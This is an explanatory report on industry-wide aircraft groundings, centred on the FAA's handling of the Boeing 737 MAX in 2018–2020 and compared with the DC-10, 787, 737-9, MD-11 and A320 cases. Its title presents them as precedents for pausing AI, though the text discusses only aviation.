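# Regulator-ordered industry-wide groundings and shutdowns as precedents for AI pauses

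## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a design that first flew in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017, and airlines began carrying passengers on it that May. Within two years, two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In March 2019 regulators around the world grounded the type, so no airline could fly it, including the many that had never had an accident with it. The American grounding lasted 20 months. Committees of both houses of Congress and the Transportation Department's inspector general later collected emails, interviews and risk estimates from the period, so the record of who knew what is unusually full.

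### How the aircraft failed

Boeing gave the MAX larger and heavier engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall, when the wings lose lift. The company wanted the aircraft to feel like its predecessor so that airlines could move their pilots across with little retraining, so its engineers added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on only one of the sensors on the nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the crew were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading passed a threshold that varied with speed and altitude, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

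When a sensor wrongly registered a steep angle, the stabilizer moved for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their trim switches, but it could begin again five seconds after they let go, and the cycle continued until someone threw two cutout switches that disabled the electric trim. The same bad reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so a crew had to sort through several apparent emergencies before identifying the real one.

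Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta with 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led MCAS to force the nose down and the pilots could not regain control, according to the investigators' account as summarised in PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*.

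Almost no MAX pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash, of a Lion Air flight. In 2016, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the system out of the crew manual, and the FAA had agreed. The FAA's own understanding of the system was limited. Insurance Journal (2020) reports, from a timeline the inspector general published that June, that the FAA first reserved the review of MCAS for itself and then, late in certification, handed final approval back to Boeing. FAA engineers examined the system in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

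### The decision not to stop, November 2018 to March 2019

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding rule for every operator of the type. The agency warned that one erroneous sensor could produce repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". The remedy was a change to the flight manual instructing crews who met these symptoms to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS, because FAA staff had removed the name from a draft. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, later told Congress that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, answered that the omission left pilots without a working picture of the system. The cues they would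 meet also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed the diagnosis the remedy depended on.

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers completed an assessment of MCAS using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which estimates how many accidents and deaths a known fault can be expected to cause. With the directive in force but the software unrepaired, they projected 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. A review board in the agency's Seattle certification office considered the result on 11 December. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying he knew of no other certified transport aircraft with such a projection; comparable analyses had produced figures of ten or fewer.

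The result rested on a handful of assumptions:

| Assumption | Value the FAA used | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fleet | 4,800 aircraft | 387 were flying in March 2019 |
| Life of the fleet | 30 years in the House committee's account, about 45 in Marco News | The two accounts do not agree |
| Crews who would respond correctly | 99 in 100 | A Boeing test pilot had failed in a simulator |
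| Deaths in each accident | Everyone on board, plus 5 bystanders for every 100 occupants | Both crashes killed everyone on board |
| Repair of the software | None, for the lifetime figure | The FAA expected one by July 2019 |

The FAA's crash projection depends mostly on its assumption about crews. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes it as the belief that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 could do so, the same method would have projected about 150 crashes, because the projection rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail. The FAA had little basis for the 99-in-100 figure. The inspector general later found that the agency lacked quantified data on how pilots react to abnormal events. Boeing did have evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to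 an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. The company told the House committee that it could find no record of having shared this with the FAA.

The lifetime projection assumed that nobody would repair the software. The FAA and Boeing both expected a repair soon, so the agency thought it was accepting a smaller risk by letting the aircraft keep flying. Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November that the repair might take about six weeks. The FAA's estimate was July 2019, and by the time of the second crash Boeing was aiming for 12 April. In the meantime, the agency counted on the directive. Dickson defended that judgement before Congress a year later, as Aerospace America reported. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's investigators that pilots are part of the system and that the regulator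 relies on them to do certain things.

The decision not to ground the aircraft was defensible given the estimates behind it. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean about one every 24 years for a fleet of 387, and only a two or three per cent chance of one before July. This rough calculation treats every aircraft as equally exposed. A regulator that grounded aircraft at that level of interim risk would ground them often. But the low estimate depended entirely on an untested guess about how pilots would react under stress, and the one accident on record, in which a crew had failed to save the aircraft, was evidence against that guess.

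It is also unclear who made the decision. The Seattle board saw the analysis, but Bahrami told investigators that he had not received the details. The FAA declined to tell DeFazio which senior officials knew about it. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues briefed DeFazio and another congressman and described Lion Air as a "one-off". A draft internal review of MCAS, dated six days earlier, had found no breach of regulations by Boeing. Boeing was meanwhile arguing that pilots needed only written material about MCAS. It delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

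### 10 to 13 March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on the morning of Sunday 10 March. China's regulator was the first to act, ordering its airlines on Monday to stop flying the MAX. Indonesia, where the Lion Air aircraft had crashed, followed the same day. Neither had any flight recorder data, only the knowledge that a new type of aircraft had crashed twice shortly after takeoff in less than five months. The FAA instead notified foreign authorities that the aircraft remained airworthy. It acknowledged outside reports of similarities to the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. The same day, an FAA employee opened and printed the unfinished February review of MCAS.

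On Tuesday 12 March the grounding spread to most of the remaining big markets. Singapore, Australia and Malaysia suspended MAX flights, followed by Britain, France, Germany and Ireland, and the European Union's aviation agency extended the ban to the whole bloc. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, telephoned President Donald Trump that day and, according to press reports, assured him that the aircraft was safe. At 6:10 that evening the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the available data showed no systemic performance problems and provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other authority had supplied data that would warrant action.

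Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on the Wednesday. Its transport minister cited satellite tracks that suggested the two flights were similar. That morning Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. Bahrami later told the House Transportation Committee that Boeing's staff overlaid the flight traces of both aircraft on a screen, and they matched. A Boeing investigator in Ethiopia had also found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and recommended grounding the fleet.

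Trump announced the grounding in person, "reversing the Federal Aviation Administration's initial support of the aircraft" (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). The FAA's order took effect at three o'clock, less than 21 hours after Elwell's statement. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat, as it followed groundings by dozens of other countries. Boeing said that it had recommended the suspension itself that day but still had "full confidence" in the aircraft's safety, Business Jet Traveler reported.

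### Did the FAA wait for data, or protect a manufacturer?

Some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the MAX sooner, while the investigation went on, because the two accidents looked alike to them. The inspector general disclosed this in an April 2023 review of the agency's emails and interviews with its officials. On 12 March, the day of the "no basis" statement, one of these engineers drafted a risk estimate. It put the danger to the fleet at more than 13 times the level that FAA guidelines allow, and an official noted at the time that this implied a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose to wait. The engineer lacked the detailed flight data needed to finish the estimate, so it never went to managers for review.

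Wallace's CNN article, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, presented the FAA's initial decision not to ground the aircraft as managers overruling their experts. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* objected to that framing and quoted the inspector general at greater length. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March but found it too coarse to compare with the detailed Lion Air record. Officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration suggesting that MCAS might not be involved. This information presumably concerned the flaps, which would explain why the part from the wreckage settled the matter so quickly.

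In May 2019, the FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that it bases its decisions on facts and data. The emails support that account, as do the events of 13 March, when the head of safety changed position within hours of seeing the traces. The inspector general concluded that waiting was consistent with the agency's usual practice, but called the processes behind that practice outdated.

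The weakness of this account lies in the standard of proof. When the FAA issued its order, it cited "some similarities" between the crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". It did not find that they had a common cause, or that MCAS had caused the second. Many people outside the agency thought they had grounds for that much by Monday. The second crash was also evidence about the risk. If the December analysis had been right, a fleet of that size should have gone decades between MCAS accidents, but another aircraft was lost after 132 days. Either something unrelated had brought down a nearly new aircraft, or the December estimate was far too low. In the draft of 12 March, the engineer took the second possibility seriously, estimating a 25 per cent chance of a crash in 60 days, which amounts to about one every seven months.

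The FAA did not apply its rule consistently. It required detailed data before it would ground the MAX, but in December 2018 it had let the aircraft keep flying on an assumption about pilots that was not based on measurement. Foreign authorities instead required evidence that the aircraft was safe to keep flying. According to the inspector general, FAA officials were frustrated that those authorities grounded the MAX without data linking the accidents.

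The House committee's staff wrote of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and they collected considerable evidence for the charge. The FAA let Boeing approve MCAS, kept the name MCAS out of the directive, and echoed the company in blaming the pilots. Between two periods at the agency, Bahrami had spent four years as a vice president of the aerospace industry's trade association, to which Boeing belongs. Criticism came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the aircraft's recertification, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

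None of this shows that anyone at the FAA delayed the grounding between 10 and 13 March for Boeing's sake. Muilenburg's call to the president is evidence that the company applied pressure, but no document has emerged in which FAA officials give that pressure as a reason, and the grounding order came a day after the call. Bahrami had played no part in certifying the MAX. The first reading fits the evidence better for those three days, but the FAA's relationship with Boeing explains more about the preceding years, and it shaped what "waiting for data" could mean in practice. Because the FAA had delegated the work that would have helped it understand MCAS, it depended on Boeing to tell it when the evidence was sufficient, and Boeing supplied the traces shown on the screen on 13 March.

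The three-day delay probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests. By the engineer's own figures, the risk of another crash in those three days was between one and two per cent, and most of the world fleet was already grounded. The delay from November to March was the harmful one.

### The emergency power

An Emergency Order of Prohibition signed by Elwell, not the president's announcement, made the grounding legally binding. The FAA printed the order in the Federal Register as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). It rests on two provisions of Title 49 of the United States Code. Section 40113(a) gives the FAA's administrator a general power to issue orders to carry out safety duties. If the administrator determines that an emergency in air commerce requires immediate action, Section 46105(c) allows the administrator to issue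 orders that take effect at once. The agency did not need a hearing, public comment or a court's permission.

The order applied to US airlines wherever they flew and to anyone flying a MAX in American territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next landing but not take off again. The FAA could still issue special permits for flights without passengers, for instance to reach a storage base or test a repair, so work on a fix could continue. Individuals and small businesses faced fines of up to $13,333 a flight, and pilots risked a $1,466 fine or the loss of their licences. For an airline, the serious sanction was the loss of its operating certificate. The order took effect before any court review, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it.

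Only 74 of the 387 aircraft belonged to US airlines, so the American order had limited legal reach. It mattered more in practice, because the FAA had certified the design and would have to approve the repair.

The order set no conditions for Boeing or the airlines to meet before flights could resume. It was to last until the administrator judged that the emergency was over. The FAA worked out the requirements afterwards with Boeing, foreign regulators and several review panels, which took most of two years.

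### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how the task grew. The investigations identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents. Boeing submitted a new software architecture in which the aircraft's two flight control computers worked at the same time. Tests of how it behaved when components failed ran from 2019 until August 2020. In December 2019, crews from four airlines flew simulated emergencies so that the FAA could study their workload. This kind of evidence had been missing a year earlier. Certification flights began at the end of June 2020. Dickson, a former airline captain, took the proposed training in September and then flew the aircraft for two hours.

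A panel with members from NASA, the Air Force and a government transport laboratory, none of whom had taken part in the original certification, reviewed Boeing's changes. A second panel, which included technical experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, Indonesia's and the European Union's, examined how the FAA had originally certified the flight controls. The FAA also determined for itself that the new design complied with regulations, a task it would normally have delegated to Boeing, according to HSToday's summary of the inspector general's 2023 review.

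On 18 November 2020 Dickson signed the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The FAA replaced the blanket prohibition with airworthiness directive 2020-24-02, which required corrective action on each existing aircraft before it could fly again. Operators had to install the new flight-control software and displays, reroute some of the wiring to the stabilizer, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. Boeing had designed the MAX to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and as late as January 2019 it was still proposing reading material instead.

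Boeing had expected the repair to take about six weeks, but it arrived almost two years later. The grounding itself caused part of the delay, because reviewers then examined the aircraft more closely and found problems unrelated to MCAS, including in the wiring, and the FAA raised its requirements. Still, the case for letting the MAX fly in December 2018 had depended on an early repair, and the expected date came from Boeing, which had misjudged the fault.

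Other countries lifted their groundings on their own schedules, whereas a few years earlier they would have followed the FAA. Brazil cleared the aircraft within days of the FAA, and Canada and the European Union did so in January 2021. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains the European decision. Their regulators were the three that had evaluated the new pilot training jointly with the FAA. China was the last large market to return the aircraft to service. Its regulator approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, almost four years after they had been the first to stop. Trade relations between the United States and China were poor throughout, so it is hard to separate the engineering reasons for the delay from the political ones.

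The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Shepardson, or about $1 billion for each month the American order lasted. Congress also rewrote the law on aircraft certification. Most of Boeing's expense came from a defect it would have had to repair anyway and from a second crash that an earlier grounding would have prevented, though the expense is sometimes cited as a reason for regulators to hesitate.

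### Boeing's delegated authority since then

American law allows the FAA to appoint a manufacturer's employees to carry out inspections and approvals on its behalf. This arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, exists because the agency has too few engineers to do all the work itself. After the crashes, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* examined how the arrangement had operated at Boeing. The FAA kept the arrangement but took back one visible part, the issuing of airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, and sent its own inspectors to examine each aircraft before delivery.

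In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737-9 in flight, which led to another, shorter grounding. The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and gave it 90 days to produce a plan for its quality problems, according to the agency's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The FAA also explored having a third party review Boeing's quality systems. Its own supervision had not recovered either, and in October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged those processes ineffective.

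Since then the FAA has returned authority to Boeing in stages. In mid-2025 it renewed the company's general delegation for three years. That September it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. How the agency judges known faults remains in dispute. The inspector general's first recommendation in 2023, which the FAA accepted, was to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. In 2026 the same office was again examining how the FAA's review board had handled a hazard on the MAX, this time an engine device that can release smoke into the aircraft after a bird strike. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that one issue was whether pilots could respond effectively when this happened.

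## Five other aircraft groundings, 1979 to 2025

The FAA also grounded the DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 787 in 2013, one version of the MAX again in 2024, and the MD-11 in 2025. Three weeks after the MD-11 order, European regulators required about 6,000 Airbus aircraft to be repaired before they could fly again. The shortest of these groundings was over in a weekend for most of the fleet, and the longest lasted six months.

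### The DC-10 in 1979

The DC-10 was a three-engined wide-body jet built by McDonnell Douglas. On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that holds it to the wing, and cut hydraulic and electrical lines. The slats on that wing, which add lift at low speed, then retracted. The crew slowed down, as crews normally do after an engine failure, without knowing that the damaged wing now needed more speed to stay up. The aircraft rolled and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

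The DC-10 already had a bad safety record. A cargo door had blown off one in flight in 1972, and the FAA had let the manufacturer handle the repair through bulletins instead of issuing an airworthiness directive. In 1974 the same failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

After the Chicago crash, the FAA first relied on inspections, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), a history of the agency in those years. On 28 May it ordered US operators to examine the engine mountings, and each DC-10 could fly again as soon as it passed. The inspections found more defects than expected, so the agency issued a stricter order the next day. It issued another on 4 June, after investigators linked cracks in the pylons to a maintenance shortcut. American Airlines and Continental had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon in one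 piece, which saved labour but risked hitting and cracking the mounting.

The Airline Passengers Association, a group with about 50,000 members, wanted the aircraft grounded until someone knew why the engine had come off. It asked the FAA, got no answer and went to court. A federal judge refused at first, citing the disruption to travellers. On 5 June the group won an order requiring the FAA to ground the fleet that night. Government lawyers challenged the order, and the judge suspended it at 9:30 that evening, before the agency had carried it out.

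About an hour and a half later, FAA officials learned of cracks on DC-10s that seemed unrelated to forklifts. They telephoned the administrator, Langhorne Bond, in London, and he agreed that the aircraft had to be grounded. Early on 6 June, 12 days after the crash, Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the design approval on which each aircraft's permission to fly depends. The agency's spokesman recalled that the only remaining doubt was about procedure, because nobody had grounded so large a fleet before and the lawyers wanted an order that would survive a challenge.

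It is hard to say how much the passengers' lawsuit contributed to the suspension. FAA staff said the new cracks were the reason, and the timing supports that explanation. But the agency had already spent a day working out how to ground the fleet, and a few hours after the suspension it dropped its objection to the judge's order.

The finding that led to the suspension was also wrong. The FAA later concluded from the maintenance records that the forklifts had caused these cracks too. The suspension was still useful because it led the agency to review the whole design. One review team found that McDonnell Douglas had not properly analysed what would happen if parts of the pylon failed. Thirty-one aircraft had pylons with loose, failed or missing fasteners.

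Bond lifted the suspension on 13 July, after 37 days. The conditions included repeated inspections of the engine mountings, some every 100 flying hours, and changes to the stall warning system. McDonnell Douglas had appealed on 15 June, arguing that the suspension lacked substantial evidence. The hearing opened and halted on 2 July, and the case became moot when the grounding ended, so the manufacturer never got a ruling on the evidence. Critics accused Bond of grounding the aircraft too hastily, keeping it grounded too long and releasing it too early.

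### What one state may do to another's airlines

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 274 DC-10s stopped flying worldwide. Of these, 138 belonged to American airlines, and the suspension of the type certificate applied to those. Later on 6 June, the FAA issued a separate rule that barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace.

Foreign governments at first followed the FAA and suspended their own certificates. On 12 June, the European civil aviation conference called the continued American grounding "irresponsible and frivolous". European regulators and airlines met that week to draw up their own inspection and maintenance programme. A board with representatives of 14 countries approved it in Zurich on 18 June, with three FAA staff watching. Britain restored its certificates the next day, 24 days before the FAA did, and other European states did the same. The United States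 let the European aircraft fly over its territory but not land.

British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair asked a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to set the ban aside. The ban had been over for more than a year when the court ruled, but the judges decided the case anyway because orders this short would otherwise always escape review. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981), they found for the airlines.

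The court based its ruling on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under Article 33, each country must accept the airworthiness certificates that another country issues to its own aircraft, provided that the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. American law required the FAA to act consistently with treaties. The agency had never alleged that the European requirements fell below that minimum, and its lawyer conceded this in court. The judges accepted that such an allegation was diplomatically awkward, but said that a government wishing to rely on it had to make it anyway.

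The government also cited Article 9 of the convention, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. The court read this as a power to keep out all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to single out one type whose safety was in doubt. Finally, the government argued that the European certificates were based on the American type certificate and lost their validity when it did. The judges declined to rule on that in general because no evidence before them showed that the Europeans had relied on the American approval. The British regulator had treated it only as a starting point and had asked for further evidence on metal fatigue and other matters.

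A state can therefore ground aircraft on its own register whenever its domestic law allows, and it can close its airspace to everyone. But to exclude another country's aircraft on safety grounds, it has to accuse that country's regulator of falling below the agreed minimum standard.

On this reading, several of the authorities that acted first in 2019 were probably in breach. The European Union and Canada barred American-registered MAX aircraft while the FAA still considered them airworthy, much as the FAA had barred European DC-10s. An American court's interpretation does not bind them, and the FAA's order ended the conflict within about a day. By then almost every other regulator had stopped MAX flights, so foreign airlines also had little reason to challenge the FAA's order.

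The restriction comes from the treaty. Countries that have not promised to recognise each other's approvals can shut out each other's products as they like. With or without a treaty, though, neither country can stop the other's operators at home. In the summer of 1979 the United States could keep European DC-10s from landing in New York, but it could not stop them from flying to Africa or Asia.

### The Boeing 787 in 2013

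The 787 was the first airliner to use lithium-ion batteries extensively. These batteries store a lot of energy for their weight but can overheat and burn. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the design, and its administrator and the transportation secretary said publicly that the aircraft was safe. On 16 January a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 began to smoke in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Nobody died in either event.

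The two Japanese airlines stopped flying the type that day. They operated 24 of the 50 aircraft then in service, so almost half the world fleet was on the ground before any regulator acted. The FAA issued a grounding directive within about a day of the second failure. The directive applied only to United Airlines' six aircraft, but other authorities adopted it.

Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent smoke or fumes about once in ten million flying hours, but the fleet had two failures in about 52,000 hours. After the second, the FAA distrusted the estimate enough to ground the fleet before it knew what had gone wrong inside the batteries. It had an equally strong reason to ground the 737 MAX after that plane's second crash, but waited three days.

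Investigators could not find out what had started the battery failures. The FAA decided to accept a design that would make the next failure harmless, rather than ground the aircraft until someone explained the fault. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and narrowed the battery's charging range. It also enclosed the battery in a sealed steel box, with a pipe to carry fumes out of the aircraft, so that a fire would run out of oxygen. The FAA approved the new design on 19 April, and airlines resumed flights about a week later, about 14 weeks after the grounding began.

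American investigators reported in late 2014 that an internal short circuit in one cell had set off the Boston fire, but they were not certain what had caused the short. Japanese investigators had no definite explanation either. If the FAA had insisted on one, the 787 might have stayed grounded for years. The objection to containment is that it doesn't make failures rarer and works only if the engineers have correctly judged how bad a failure can get. An early test came in January 2014, when a cell vented in a Japan Airlines 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport and the damage stayed inside the box.

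### The 737-9 in January 2024

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the cabin wall. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit that airlines with fewer seats do not need. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was seriously injured. Alaska Airlines stopped flying all 65 of its 737-9s that night. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, less than 24 hours after the blowout.

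The remedy looked simple, since mechanics only had to check that each plug was properly fastened. United and Alaska soon found loose bolts on some of their other aircraft. The FAA then made the restart harder than the airlines had expected. Beene (2024) reported in *FAA hardens stance on grounded 737 Max 9 jets* that the agency refused to approve Boeing's inspection instructions until it had seen results from trying them on 40 aircraft. The airlines cancelled hundreds of flights in the first week while they waited.

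In 1979 the FAA released DC-10s as each one passed an inspection, then discovered that the inspection was inadequate. It rewrote its instructions twice in a week before grounding the whole fleet. In 2024 it tested the inspection before releasing any aircraft. This kept the planes on the ground some days longer, but the FAA did not have to ground them again after it approved the procedure on 24 January. Alaska resumed flying them two days later, three weeks after the accident.

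### The MD-11 in November 2025

The MD-11 is a later, longer development of the DC-10, and by 2025 only cargo airlines still flew it. Boeing became responsible for the design when it took over McDonnell Douglas. On 4 November 2025 the left engine and pylon came off a UPS MD-11 as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed into buildings beyond the runway. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

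In this case Boeing acted before the FAA. On Friday 7 November it recommended that the three airlines operating the MD-11 suspend flights while its engineers studied the problem, according to Air Cargo News. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s that evening. The FAA issued its emergency directive on Saturday, and FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* described it as formalising what the two airlines had already done. Only 57 MD-11s were flying at the time, and nearly as many were in storage.

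On 14 November the agency extended the grounding to the DC-10 and its converted version, the MD-10, because their pylons were similar, although neither model had been in the accident. In FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which contains the wider order, the agency put the number of American aircraft affected at 167 and acknowledged that the cause of the separation was still under investigation. It issued the order because it considered the same unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the design.

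The FAA took a different legal route from those of 1979 and 2019, issuing an airworthiness directive. A directive is a regulation, and an agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and take comments before adopting it. The FAA skipped that step under an exception for "good cause" and invited comments afterwards. A directive also has to tell operators what to do, so it comes with a restart condition, unlike the open-ended order that stopped the MAX. Here the condition was mostly a placeholder, because airlines had to inspect and repair each aircraft by a method that an FAA manager had approved, and no such method existed yet. Broderick pointed out in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* that the practical effect was to give investigators time while removing the risk of a second crash.

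Investigators traced the failure to a bearing in the pylon's rear mounting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in January 2026 that fatigue cracks had spread around the bearing's entire outer ring. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, Boeing wrote to operators in 2011 about four broken rings on three aircraft and told them that the problem did not endanger flight. It recommended a redesigned bearing only where the old one had become unserviceable. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, noted that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had classed the same kind of failure as a danger to flight.

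Boeing and FAA officials admitted at hearings in May 2026 that they had not realised a broken bearing could lead to the failure of the lugs that hold the engine to the wing. UPS had never required the detailed inspection that might have found the cracks, and it blamed Boeing's reassurance for this (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*).

In late April, Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. The agency approved Boeing's repair in early May, after a six-month grounding, provided airlines replaced the bearing before flying the planes again. FedEx had helped develop the new part and made its first two MD-11 cargo flights since the grounding that month.

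UPS chose to retire its MD-11s rather than return them to service, which left FedEx and the much smaller Western Global as the only airlines with any, according to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx retired five of its own and brought back the other 29 slowly, because mechanics had to remove the pylons and ship them to its maintenance bases. Nearly two months after the FAA's approval, only four were flying, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx: Four MD-11s Back in Service, More to Follow*. Most had returned by the end of September. In late November, one of them overran a runway at Miami, and the NTSB is investigating the accident. FedEx still plans to keep the type until 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

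### The Airbus A320 family in November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. Several passengers needed hospital treatment, but nobody died. After investigating for four weeks, Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch and roll, if it was running a recent version of its software.

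Airbus warned operators on Friday 28 November, and the European Union's aviation agency issued an emergency directive the same day. From the end of Saturday, no affected aircraft could carry passengers until its operator had fixed the problem with its computer. The FAA issued a matching order. The orders covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family jets in service. They came on one of the busiest travel weekends of the year in the United States.

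Most of them needed the previous version of the software reloaded, which took a few hours. Several hundred older aircraft needed different hardware. By Monday, Airbus said fewer than 100 were still waiting. Some airlines cancelled flights, but many did the work overnight and barely changed their schedules. This stop involved by far the most aircraft of those described here and was also the shortest.

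Going back to earlier software is quick because regulators have already approved it and airlines have flown with it for years. But it is an option only if the fault came with a recent change, the old version still works with the rest of the aircraft, and operators are willing to give up whatever the new version improved. The MAX did not meet the first condition. MCAS had been part of the aircraft since its first passenger flight, so Boeing had no earlier version to restore.

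### Did regulators become faster after 2019?

| Aircraft | Trigger | First to act | Time from trigger to binding order | Restart condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Engine separated, 273 deaths | Passengers' group, through a court | 12 days | Repeated inspections, changes to stall warning | 37 days in the US, about 13 in Europe |
| 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | Two Japanese airlines | 9 days after the first, about 1 after the second | New battery enclosure | About 14 weeks |
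| 737-9, 2024 | Door plug blew out, no deaths | Alaska Airlines | Less than 1 day | Approved inspection of each aircraft | 3 weeks |
| MD-11, 2025 | Engine separated, 15 deaths | Boeing, then UPS and FedEx | 4 days | New bearing | 6 months |
| A320 family, 2025 | Sudden descent, no deaths | Airbus, with the European regulator | 29 days | Earlier software or replacement hardware | A few days for nearly all |

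The time regulators took to order a grounding shows no steady trend. The two American orders since 2019 came quickly, and the FAA issued both on weaker evidence than it had demanded for the MAX. It grounded the 737-9 after one event that killed nobody, and the MD-11 without knowing why the engine had come off. But it had also grounded the 787 without knowing the cause, six years before the MAX. Its insistence on detailed flight data in March 2019 looks more like an exception than an old standard it has since abandoned.

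The kind of defect explains more. When an engine is lying beside a runway or a cabin wall has a hole in it, investigators know at once which part to worry about on every other aircraft. The MAX's fault left much less evidence in the wreckage. The A320 fault was equally hard to see, and regulators let thousands of aircraft fly for four weeks while Airbus looked for it. They may have been right to, since a single unexplained incident without deaths would be weak grounds for stopping 6,000 aircraft. Still, this case came well after 2019 and shows no sign that regulators had learned from the MAX to ground aircraft first and investigate afterwards.

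How long a grounding lasts depends largely on whether a fix is ready, which is why the A320s were back within days and the MD-11s took half a year. The decision to ground does not seem to depend on a ready fix, since the FAA grounded the 787 and the MD-11 before anyone had one.

Manufacturers and airlines may have changed more than the regulators. In 2019 Boeing defended the MAX until the morning of the American grounding, but in 2025, three days after the crash, it recommended that airlines stop flying the MD-11. Much less money was at stake with the MD-11. Boeing's income depended on the MAX, whereas the MD-11 had long been out of production and made up only a small share of the UPS and FedEx fleets, as OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025) noted.

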